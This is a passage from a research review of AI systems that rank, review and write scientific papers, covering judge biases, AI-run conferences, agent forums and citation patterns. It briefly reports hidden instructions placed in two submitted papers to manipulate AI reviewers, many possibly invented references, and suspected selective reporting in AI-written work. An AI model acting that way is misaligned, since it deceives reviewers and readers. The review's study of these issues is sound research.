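The disagreements varied by field. GPT-4o mini accepted 12 per cent of the papers on learning theory, while the human reviewers accepted 50 per cent. In robotics, the model accepted 56 per cent, compared with the reviewers' 32 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model's training data contained a lot of practical material, or that the model struggled with advanced mathematics. Newer models are far better at mathematics, so the second cause may matter less now. The instruction to consider "practical implications" could also be responsible.

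The AI ranking also favoured familiar topics. The researchers represented each abstract's meaning as a list of numbers and measured its distance from the most similar abstract at the same conference. At every conference in the test, the top AI choices were closer to their nearest neighbours than the top human choices were. This distance measures how unusual a topic is rather than how original the work is, so a dull paper on an odd subject would score high on it. Still, a system that used this ranking to decide what to develop next would tend to move towards crowded topics.

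Compared with human reviewers, the AI ranking also favoured prestigious institutions. Ten institutions produced 37.2 per cent of its top-tier papers at ICLR 2024, against 26.7 per cent of the human reviewers' top tier. At ICLR 2023 the figures were 43.8 and 27.0 per cent. Yet the prompt had no field for authors or affiliations. The judge may have recognised some papers from its training data or picked up clues in the text. A simpler explanation is that papers from big laboratories have features that the judge scores highly, such as large experiments or polished writing. In that case, hiding the names would not stop the ranking from favouring high-status institutions.

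### A retest with newer papers

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, ran the same pairwise method on papers from ICLR 2025, with models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu. They checked the results against the average score from the human reviewers. They also tested systems that score one paper at a time, including the reviewer from the AI Scientist, an early system for automated research. In addition, they trained a small model of their own to compare papers.

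| Method | Model | Rank correlation with human scores | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | OpenAI | 0.26 | 59% |
| Pairwise comparison | Google | 0.24 | 58% |
| Pairwise comparison | Zhipu | 0.30 | 61% |
| One paper at a time | OpenAI | 0.31 | 60% |
| One paper at a time | Google | 0.17 | 56% |
| One paper at a time | Zhipu | 0.30 | 59% |
| Pairwise, after training | Small open model | 0.41 | 64% |

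Guessing would order half of the pairs correctly, so the general-purpose models did only modestly better than chance. No system could get every pair right, because the human scores are noisy. With the pairwise method, the kappa for acceptance decisions was between 0.13 and 0.17, close to the 0.14 for ICLR 2024.

The retest does not confirm that comparing papers in pairs is much better than scoring them separately. With two of the three models, the AI Scientist's reviewer, which scores papers separately, did about as well as pairwise comparison, although another single-paper system did much worse. The large advantage in the original test may have depended on GPT-4o mini's tendency to give almost every paper the same score, or on the use of citations to measure quality.

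Some newer AI reviewers do better. The developers of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer calibrated its scores on ICLR 2025 reviews. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), those scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers agree with each other. But agreement with reviewers is becoming a less independent test. An AI detector classified about 21 per cent of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. If that figure is roughly right, comparing an AI ranking with that year's reviewer scores would partly measure agreement between AI systems.

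### Project APE

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) runs a tournament for economics papers. The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich started the project to see whether AI can evaluate public policies without human help. An agent chooses a policy, downloads public data, analyses it and writes a full paper. The paper then competes with other AI-written papers and with recent articles from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

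The writing agent runs on Anthropic's Claude. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes an ensemble of 11 models from seven providers that handles idea ranking, review, code checks and the tournament, and says no model may evaluate its own work. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that the tournament judge compares two papers but isn't told which is AI-generated, and that the project swaps their positions. The judge was Google's Gemini 3 Flash in February 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by April.

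Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the ratings on 13 April 2026. The 981 AI papers with at least one match had a mean Elo of 1263, and the 41 human papers had a mean of 1743. On TrueSkill's cautious lower bound, the means were 12.3 for AI papers and 27.8 for human papers. Zampa's June revision still uses these April ratings. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, reports that human papers won 82.9 per cent of their matches. The Elo formula predicts that a human paper rated at its group's mean would beat an AI paper rated at its group's mean 94 per cent of the time. The overall win rate is lower because ratings vary a lot within each group.

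The judge passes a basic test, because it prefers papers published in top journals to the hundreds that an automated system produced. This also shows that AI judges don't always favour AI writing. But the test is easy, because the judge could tell the two groups apart by their data or style, and its training data may have included the published articles or earlier drafts of them. The result doesn't show whether the order among the 981 AI papers is meaningful, and an AI research system would mostly rely on that part of the ranking.

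Li's analysis gives some indication of whether a high rank means better science. To score the ideas, Li had a language model summarize each paper in 120 to 150 words, leaving out results and technical details. Two models that Li and two colleagues had trained on past publication decisions then estimated how likely each idea was to be exceptional. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the execution by grading the full text on six criteria, including the data, the statistical methods and the writing.

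Tournament rank had a correlation of 0.40 with the execution score but only 0.22 with the idea score. Part of the 0.40 comes from using the same model as both tournament judge and execution grader. The idea scores are biased in a different way, because the two models that produced them learned to judge ideas from the prestige of the journals that published them, mainly in management research.

Li also found that AI papers trailed human ones by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and by 0.90 on execution. Only 7 of 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both. An agent that learned from its tournament results would therefore have more incentive to improve its execution than its ideas, even though its ideas are further behind.

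### Weaker papers or a biased judge?

Zampa tested whether AI papers do better when they stay close to existing research. The measure, called literature support, compares each paper's abstract with about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. A model turns each abstract into a vector, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between abstracts $i$ and $j$, with 1 as the maximum. For the 100 most similar abstracts, $N(i)$, the support score is

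$$S_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \exp\left(\frac{s_{ij} - 1}{\tau}\right).$$

The parameter $\tau$ sets how quickly an abstract's influence fades as it becomes less similar. A paper in a crowded area has many near neighbours and a high score. Zampa then estimated how tournament ratings change with support, after adjusting for how many matches a paper had played and how many were against AI papers.

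Among AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in support predicted a gain of 45 Elo points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 83. A paper with that lead would win about 56 per cent of matches against an otherwise equal paper. The estimated gain ranged from 33 to 95 points across all the values of $\tau$ that Zampa tried. Among the 41 human papers, the estimate was 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56.

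One possible explanation is that AI agents write weaker papers when they have less earlier work to draw on. Another is that the judge finds familiar topics more convincing, whatever the quality of the paper. Such a bias would go against the judge's instructions to reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom. Zampa leans towards the first explanation, because a judge that favours familiar topics should also favour human papers on those topics, and the human papers show no clear gain.

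The human sample is too small to support that argument. The interval for the human papers' slope includes 45 points, so they could have the same slope as the AI papers. The two slopes differ by about 34 points, with a standard error of about 30. Zampa also ran a joint model of both groups, which showed no statistically clear difference between their slopes on Elo. It showed a clear difference of 3.3 points on the TrueSkill lower bound, but the slopes from separate models differ by only 0.9 points. The finding depends on how the model handles the adjustments for matches and opponents.

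The human papers also came from two demanding journals, where an article on an obscure topic may need to be especially good to get in. The human papers on unfamiliar topics would then be better on average, which could offset a judge's preference for familiar topics. Zampa acknowledges that a fairer comparison would include rejected and unpublished human work.

The ICLR results make a biased judge more plausible. People wrote those papers, so a weakness in AI writing can't explain why GPT-4o mini chose more familiar topics than human reviewers did. But Project APE used a different judge in a different field, and human reviewers may themselves prefer unusual topics. A biased judge and a weakness in the AI papers could also both contribute to Project APE's results. To help separate the two, human economists could rate a sample of the AI papers without seeing the tournament results. If the gain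 from literature support disappeared in their ratings, that would suggest the judge was the cause, whereas a gain that remained would suggest a real difference in the papers.

### Position and self-preference

Position bias is the easiest of a judge's faults to detect, because the order of the papers can be changed while their content stays the same. Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before they trained it. The model tended to choose the first paper in each comparison. That was always the paper with the lower identification number, so papers with low numbers ended up higher in the final ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit did not remove the bias, but training the model on comparisons with known answers reduced it enough that the ranking no longer correlated significantly with the identification numbers.

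Swapping positions stops the bias from favouring particular papers, but it doesn't recover the information lost when a judge chooses by position. Suppose a judge picks the first paper regardless of quality in 30 per cent of its comparisons and is right in 70 per cent of the rest. With random positions, its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 64 per cent, so the ranking needs more comparisons to become reliable than it would without the bias.

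Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. Co-Scientist is exposed to this bias because Gemini both writes and judges the hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues therefore had four other model versions rank the outputs for the 11 expert-rated goals. Three of them ranked Co-Scientist first, including OpenAI's o3-mini and a version of o1, even though an o1 model was one of the competitors. Favouritism within the Gemini family can't explain the OpenAI models' rankings, but a preference shared by many language models still could.

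RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) describes a tournament run by Grundl, an economist at the Federal Reserve. Using the same data, 146 human research teams and three AI systems estimated the effect of DACA, an American immigration programme, on full-time employment. They completed three tasks, each of which gave them less freedom to choose their methods. Grundl then formed 300 groups, each with one human submission and one from each AI system. Three AI judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a report on every group.

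In Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, all three judges produced the same average ranking: GPT-5.4 first, GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Opus 4.6 third and the human teams last. Claude ranked its own submissions below those of both OpenAI models, and Gemini, which had no submissions, agreed with the other judges. Self-preference therefore did not decide the order, though it may have changed some scores.

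This agreement doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because the three judges may all favor the tidy code and thorough explanations that AI systems produce. The estimates help only a little, since nobody knows the policy's true effect. Humans and AI systems reached similar median estimates, but the human estimates included more extreme values, some of which may be mistakes. The result looks like the reverse of Project APE's, where human papers win easily. But Project APE uses finished articles from top journals, while Grundl's human teams submitted code and short write-ups for a set task.

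### Circular preferences

Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, are easy to count in a tournament where every item meets every other once. In any trio without a circle, one item beats the other two. An item with $w_i$ wins is the top of $w_i(w_i-1)/2$ such trios, so the number of circles among $N$ items is

$$\frac{N(N-1)(N-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

Ten items form 120 trios. A judge that picked winners at random would produce circles in a quarter of them, or 30 on average, so a few circles don't prove that a judge's criteria conflict. To show a conflict, researchers would need to repeat the same matches and check whether the same circle recurs.

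The count can also help identify what kind of errors a judge makes. If each verdict is right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, a trio forms a circle with probability $p(1-p)$. At 60 per cent accuracy, about the level in the ICLR 2025 retest, that is 24 per cent. A judge with the same accuracy but far fewer circles would have a stable order of preference that differs from the human one. This would be a more serious fault, because the errors would be consistent and extra comparisons would not correct them.

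### Famous authors

Researchers can test directly for a bias towards fame by giving a judge the same manuscript under different names. If the version with the famous name scores higher, the judge is deferring to the name, since nothing else has changed. Most of the rankings described so far can't show this effect, because they leave the names out. Project APE's comparisons are blind, and the ICLR prompts contained no author field.

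Removing names doesn't fully protect against reputation bias, because many papers circulate as drafts before publication and an AI judge may have seen a manuscript with its authors' names during training. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list unfair advantages for authors with prestigious institutions, seniority or fame among the recognised worries about AI reviewers. For agents, the risk is greater in systems that deliberately display reputations, as ASCollab does when agents look for collaborators.

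### Good reviews and unbiased rankings

King and Worthington's experiment gives the strongest case for AI reviewers. They used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated the quality of the reviews they received as high or very high.

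Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 compared the AI reviews with the human ones, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews scored much higher on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

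To address possible bias in the AI judge, King and Worthington chose one from a different model family, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the result, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The editors' verdicts matter most, because they don't depend on an AI judge. The experiment did not measure whether the papers improved after revision.

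Other studies find a smaller gap between AI and human reviewers. CMU researchers asked scientists to assess each point in a set of reviews, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AI reviews cover more of the concerns that human reviewers raise than a single human review does, but that most of this advantage disappears after adjusting for length.

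In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) found that human and AI judges disagreed. Economists ranked three AI reports on their own work, 44 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier research). One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the others came from two systems in which several agents debated. The economists preferred the single pass, but Gemini, whose model family had written none of the reports, would have put one of the debate systems first.

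The disagreement over human reports was larger. The economists who could still remember their journal's referee report usually ranked it above every AI report, and none ranked it last. When three AI judges ranked reports in another part of the study, they nearly always put the referee's report last. The economists may have remembered the human report too favorably, especially if it had helped to get the paper published. But the AI judges' ranking shows why King and Worthington needed human editors to confirm their own verdict.

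Even if AI reviews are now better than the best human ones, an AI ranking of papers could still be biased. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers were supposed to help the author, not focus on whether a draft met a particular standard or suited a particular journal. Reviewers can do that very well without judging whether the paper is better than another one.

The difference is easier to see if a judge's score for paper $i$ has three parts:

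$$s_i = q_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the paper's quality, $b_i$ is a consistent bias for or against papers of that kind, and $e_i$ is random error. King and Worthington compared two reviews of the same paper, so a bias against learning theory, say, would not help either review to win. A ranking compares different papers, and there the difference in bias counts as if it were a difference in quality. A reviewer could find every real mistake in a theory paper and in a robotics paper, and still put the robotics paper first too often because it gives more weight to practical use.

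Adding more comparisons reduces random error but leaves $b_i$ unchanged. Averaging 100 independent verdicts, for example, cuts the typical random error to a tenth. With three million comparisons, the ICLR ranking had little random error left, and more comparisons would not have removed its bias toward familiar topics and well-known institutions.

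## What happened when AI systems both wrote and reviewed the papers?

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, used AI systems as both authors and reviewers, whereas in the ICLR tests and the rapidPeer experiment, AI systems judged papers written by people. Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI organised the conference, and more than 1,800 people registered. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), give the fullest account in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*.

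### The Agents4Science conference

Every Agents4Science paper needed an AI system as its first author. The website compared this role to that of a sole first author on an ordinary paper. People could suggest ideas, check results and give feedback, but the AI had to write the code, produce the figures and draft the text. This excluded papers that relied heavily on human laboratory work. Authors also had to state how much of the work the AI had done at each stage: forming the hypothesis, designing the experiments, analysing the data and writing.

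The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored each of the remaining 253. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19 per cent of the complete submissions. Other accounts differ slightly. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025) gives 314 submissions. In Scimex's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025), the computer scientist David Powers, who attended, recalls 254 complete submissions and 80 finalists. The organisers' figures are more reliable because the organisers ran the process and their figures are consistent with each other.

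The AI did at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage in 23.3 per cent of submissions and 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve more human guidance, but the evidence for this is thin. The accepted share amounts to about seven papers, compared with the eleven expected from the rate among submissions, and chance could easily produce that gap. The AI did more than half of the work at every stage in almost the same share of both groups, 56.7 per cent of submissions and 55.3 per cent of accepted papers.

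### Three reviewers with different standards

The AI reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three used the same prompt and the NeurIPS 2025 scale of 1 to 6. The organisers calibrated them on anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, revising the prompt to make the AI scores correlate as closely as possible with the human ones. (*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose developers submitted a paper to the conference, gives the years as 2024 and 2025.) ICLR publishes its reviews, so the models may have been trained on some of them, which would make the calibration look better than it was.

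Correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. A reviewer that adds two points to every paper correlates with the human scores exactly as well as before. This may be why the three reviewers ended up with such different standards:

| Reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human score (79 finalists) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

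The average correlation between two of the reviewers was 0.48, so they agreed moderately about which papers were better but disagreed about how good the papers were.

If Gemini had been equally generous to every paper, this would have changed how many papers passed, but not their order. A 6 from Gemini still made the cutoff much easier to pass. A paper needed 12 points to average 4, so with a 6 from Gemini it could pass with a 3 ("borderline reject" on the NeurIPS scale) from each of the other two reviewers. Powers recalls that Gemini gave the vast majority of papers a 6. That can't be true of all 253, because Gemini's average score was 4.23, so at most 65 per cent could have had a 6, even if all the others had a 1. It may be true of the finalists.

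The comparison with human scores is harder to interpret because it covers only the 79 finalists. These papers were selected for their high AI scores, so they include the ones the AI reviewers overrated, and the comparison probably makes the AI reviewers look more generous than they were overall. Human experts did not review the 174 papers below the cutoff, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected. The experts don't seem to have been very impressed by the finalists. Gemini could give at most 6, so a typical gap of 2.73 suggests that the average human score was not much above 3.

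### What the reviewers caught and missed

The AI reviewers were good at finding contradictions within a paper. One noticed that the text gave an R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.0148 while a table gave 0.005. All three reviewers found mismatches between one paper's abstract and its content, including conflicting claims about which biomarker best predicted the course of a disease. They sometimes agreed with the human expert, as when both objected that a transport study covered only two overlapping lines outside peak hours.

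The AI reviewers did worse at judging whether the evidence was good enough. Gemini called one paper on human-like text generation "technically flawless". The human reviewer saw that the analysis of its three datasets was incomplete, and suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had reported only the favourable results. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed some of the finalists, told Science News that the papers were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". These are individual examples, and Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many errors the AI and human reviewers each caught.

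Some errors are almost impossible to find by reading the manuscript alone. Min Min Fong, an economist whose team studied car-towing fees in San Francisco, found that the AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's rules, and she had to check the original source to correct it. The organisers automatically searched for every reference in every paper. They found matches for all the references in 111 papers, or 44 per cent, and the search flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in each of the other 142. A separate scan found instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers, and the organisers rejected both.

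All three models are now more than a year old, and King and Worthington's results suggest that current ones write much better reviews. The difference in standards may last longer, because it depends on the prompt and the papers as well as the model. GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer at Agents4Science. But in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) gave six OpenAI models 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference, and GPT-5 accepted nearly two-thirds of them. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

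### What the conference can show about status

An AI reviewer could favour a paper because of the model that wrote it. Bianchi and colleagues do not say whether the reviewers could see which model wrote each paper. They also do not report whether any model's papers did better with a reviewer from the same family, and no such analysis seems to have appeared since. GPT models contributed to 62.5 per cent of the accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude to 33.3 per cent each (some papers used several models). Without the same figures for all submissions, these shares could just reflect which models people used.

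The organisers made the papers, checklists and reviews public, so somebody could still test whether the AI reviewers favoured papers by their own models. The test would need two reviewers, because GPT-5 might score GPT papers above Claude papers only because they are better. Suppose GPT-5 gives GPT papers 0.5 points more than Claude papers, while Claude Sonnet 4 gives them only 0.2 more. The remaining 0.3 would point to favouritism by one or both reviewers, since the quality of the papers and the strictness of each reviewer cancel out. Any paper written by more than one model would have to be left out, which might leave too few for a clear answer.

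There is some direct evidence that a visible reputation can affect AI reviewers. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) had AI reviewers score the same submissions with different descriptions of the author's reputation. Across several versions of the experiment, submissions scored 0.18 to 0.39 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the author was described as having a high reputation rather than a low one. The difference is small, but it could decide cases near a cutoff. The experiment doesn't show that a model's name would have the same effect.

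Agents4Science left almost no room for agents to build reputations. It had one round of submissions, with no replies to reviewers and no revisions. The first author was usually a general-purpose model that many unrelated teams could use, rather than a persistent agent with its own record. The best papers won prizes and computing credit, but there was no later round in which that success could influence reviews. In August 2026, the website for Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) still showed only that edition, and there is no sign of a second.

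### Conferences and archives that followed

The nearest successor is ICAIS 2025, a conference open to both AI-generated and human-written papers. It ran on AiraXiv, a publishing platform that Pan, Lu and colleagues built for human and AI authors (*AiraXiv*, 2026). Three AI reviewers assessed each of the 114 submissions, and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 26 of the 82 AI-generated papers (31.7 per cent) and 16 of the 32 human-written ones (50 per cent). The correlation between the AI scores and the experts' decisions was 0.43. If the experts read the AI reviews before deciding, the reviews' influence could explain part of that correlation.

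The AI reviewers at ICAIS also gave AI-generated papers lower scores than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers did not systematically favour AI writing. The lower scores are evidence against a large bias, but they could hide a small one if the AI-generated papers were weaker.

AiraXiv continues to operate outside the conference. AI agents can submit papers, read reviews, comment and post new versions without using the website, and the AI reviews are advisory and don't block publication. *aiXiv* is stricter and requires "accept" votes from at least three of five AI reviewers, though authors can revise and resubmit. Accepted work gets a permanent identifier and a record that credits the model's developer and any human who started the project. Readers can then like it and comment on it, so a paper can keep gaining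 standing after the vote. By December 2025, *aiXiv* had a public site that describes its peer reviewers as AI or human.

A panel of five reviewers is much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent when they all make the same errors. AI reviewers are probably somewhere in between. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0 per cent on average, compared with 3.1 per cent for two human reviewers. Such shared preferences can make a vote look more decisive than it is.

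### Laboratories and forums for agents

The platforms that came after Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, give agents more lasting identities. Weidener and colleagues built two of them. On one, ClawdLab, agents join laboratories as a principal investigator, research analyst, scout, critic or synthesizer. The role limits what an agent can do. A scout can only review literature, for example, and a critic can only write critiques. Each agent also has a file that sets its reasoning style and attitude to risk, and the platform logs the agent's actions.

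When an agent finishes a task, any member of the laboratory can file a critique, which the group has to resolve before a vote. Only the principal investigator can start the vote, and it is supposed to check the evidence first with outside tools, such as a program that predicts protein structures. At least half of the active members, and no fewer than two, must vote to approve or reject, and a strict majority decides. These rules make it harder to win by adding voters, but they put one agent formally above the others from the start, whatever its record. In February 2026 only the developers' own agents were using ClawdLab, and Weidener and colleagues had not yet tested its incentives with outsiders.

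Their other platform, Beach.science, is an open forum with fewer rules. Agents have roles, but only as a guide, and any agent can post a hypothesis, comment on others or run an analysis. In February 2026 it had 52 agents, 924 hypotheses and 2,206 comments. A later presentation by the team, AlphaGrowth's *Science Beach Virtual Lab Updates*, reports 608 agents, 2,300 hypotheses and 11,000 comments. A short outside assessment, *Links and short posts on agent swarms and autonomous/agent-mediated science*, finds a lot of noise there but describes some agents as "genuinely better than others". If so, an agent's track record could help readers decide what to look at.

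As of February 2026, Beach.science planned to reward productive agents with computing resources but had not yet started. The platform would score agents on rigour, novelty and usefulness to other agents, and would measure usefulness by those other agents' engagement and citations. An agent could therefore score higher partly because it got attention early.

Several other venues let agents review one another or build up a public record:

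- ClawInstitute, which Harvard researchers launched in March 2026, lets agents post research, criticise it and use more than 1,000 scientific tools. In an early test, agents proposed changes to a protein over several rounds and saw results from existing laboratory experiments after each one. Ada Fang, one of the project's leaders, warns in John (2026), in *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate*, that AI models tend to be very similar and very agreeable.
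- Agent4Science, which has nearly the same name as the Stanford conference but no connection with it, is a social network from the University of Chicago. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, people give the agents personalities and areas of expertise, and the agents share papers, write reviews and debate.
- *ClawdReview* has agents review papers from the preprint server arXiv. People like or dislike the reviews, and the site ranks the most popular agents. The ranking gives AI reviewers a visible reputation, but it measures popularity with readers, who may not have checked whether a review was correct.

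*preprint servers of AI generated papers* lists more archives, including clawXiv, ai-archive.io and the Journal of AI-generated Papers, as well as AgentRxiv, a shared server where groups of agents read one another's reports. Attracting participants to these venues can be harder than opening them. In *ai agents publishing and reviewing scientific papers*, the founder of one such platform asks for just one or two people to propose a question or review something, and wonders whether the idea is premature.

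The counts measure activity, but none of these venues seems to have published a test of whether an agent's track record changes how other agents treat its work.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

In a much larger trial, AAAI-26, a major artificial intelligence conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews replaced no human reviewers and contained no scores or recommendations, so they did not rank the papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the reviews in under 24 hours for less than $1 per paper. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for finding technical errors, but considered them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Only 13.8 per cent of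 the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 49.4 per cent said it had missed something that a human would probably have caught.

### Experiment or imitation?

Several researchers objected to Agents4Science on principle. Raffaele Ciriello, who studies information systems at the University of Sydney, told Scimex that it was at worst "an unfunny parody of what science is meant to be", because science depends on interpretation and criticism among people. Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at UNSW Canberra, argued that authors must be able to consent and to answer for their work, and that an AI system can do neither. Karin Verspoor of RMIT University raised a more practical concern, that AI models are least reliable as reviewers at the edge of what is known, where research happens.

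The organisers' website calls the conference a "transparent sandbox" and says that mistakes by AI authors and reviewers would be instructive. The organisers did not claim that AI was ready for these roles. They argued that bans on AI authorship encourage researchers to hide how much they use AI, which makes its behaviour harder to study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems* (2025), Ali Knott, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, says that the conference is fine as an experiment, but that it would be a misconception to treat it as a substantive research conference.

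The results support the organisers on this narrower point. Without the public reviews and the human comparison, outsiders would not know how much Gemini and GPT-5 differed. But openness doesn't determine who is responsible for an error. The conference relied on human co-authors to take that responsibility, and more than half of the papers still had at least one suspect reference.

The standing venues could in principle hold the agents themselves to account, since an agent with a bad record might lose readers or computing time. Molecule, one of the organisations behind Beach.science, describes it in *What happens when you give scientific AI agents a research forum* as a place where agents are "accountable, auditable". Such accountability only works if an agent can't easily abandon its record. Weidener and colleagues recount that a researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of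 thousands of accounts on Moltbook. An operator who can do that has little reason to care about the reputation of any one account.

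## Do AI systems cite what is already cited?

Beach.science plans to count citations from other agents towards an agent's score, and ASCollab already adds them to its agents' profiles. These citations give credit, but they can also change which papers later agents find. An agent usually begins with a search tool that returns a short list of papers. It cites a few of them, which raises their citation counts. If the tool sorts by citation count or shows the count beside each title, the next agent is more likely to cite the same papers.

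It helps to split the process in two. For any one paper,

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{shown}).$$

A search tool that sorts by citation count can concentrate new citations on papers that are already highly cited, even if agents choose at random from the results. Suppose 100 papers are relevant to a query, the tool shows the 20 with the most citations, and each agent cites 3 of those at random. Each of the 20 then has a 15 per cent chance of being cited by any given agent, the other 80 have no chance, and the Gini coefficient of the new citations approaches 0.8 as the number of agents grows. If the tool instead showed each agent a random 20 of the 100, every paper would have a 3 per cent chance and the Gini coefficient would approach 0.

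The second factor depends on the agent. A visible count can raise it, as Chupilkin found by giving randomly chosen papers a head start. Training can also raise it, because a language model has probably read far more about famous papers than obscure ones and may choose the famous ones without seeing any count.

### References from memory

The early experiments gave the models no search tool and no citation counts, so any preference had to come from training. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took papers from four AI conferences, hid the in-text citations, and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest references for them. The suggested references resembled the original ones but tended to be more highly cited, even after the researchers adjusted for year, title length, number of authors and venue.

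In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 10,000 papers across the sciences and humanities. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, venue and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper had. About 43 per cent of the nearly 275,000 suggestions matched a real publication. In every field, the matched suggestions had a higher median citation count than the papers' own references. More than 60 per cent of the matched suggestions were in the top 1 per cent of their field and year by citations, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

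A model that could recall only famous papers would produce this result even without a bias toward citing them. To partly control for this, the researchers compared the real suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most-cited human references, and the gap remained. So GPT-4o wasn't just recalling the best-known references from each paper, though it may still be unable to recall most of the wider literature.

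The other differences were smaller. The real suggestions had the same median publication year as the human references but included fewer papers from before 2000 and fewer very recent ones. Most had one to three authors, while most human references had two to six, perhaps because short author lists are easier to reproduce. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten journals GPT-4o suggested most often, but not among the ten that the human authors cited most often.

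Newer models show the same bias towards highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models. Among the suggested papers that actually exist, the median citation count ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, and two GPT-5 models had the highest medians. The medians for the four fields in the test were only 50 to 100. Human authors also tend to cite papers that are better known than average, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and people.

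Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, made a closer comparison. They removed the citation sentences from 1,746 language-processing papers and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to write replacements that fitted the surrounding text. The size of the bias depended on what the sentence was for:

- In sentences that supported a claim, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human choices.
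- In sentences that criticised or contrasted, the gap was much smaller, and two models chose less-cited papers than people did. The models' choices were also 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Missing knowledge of recent work doesn't fully explain this, because the pattern remained among papers old enough for every model to know.
- In background mentions, the papers that the models chose had teams only 0.30 to 0.61 times as large.

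The models cited a paper's own authors or their direct collaborators in at most 1.6 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 10 per cent for human authors. This is weak evidence that AI authors wouldn't favour their own work or that of their collaborators, because the prompt didn't name the paper's authors. In the earlier experiment, however, GPT-4o was given the names and still produced fewer self-citations than the human authors had.

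### A preference without any visible status

These tests can't show whether a model favours a paper for its fame or for its content. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed every visible sign of fame from 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a method for training small AI models to imitate larger ones. Each prompt gave a model 30 of these papers, drawn at random, and let it cite at most 10 in a short review or position piece. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names were invented, the years were random, and venues and citation counts were left out.

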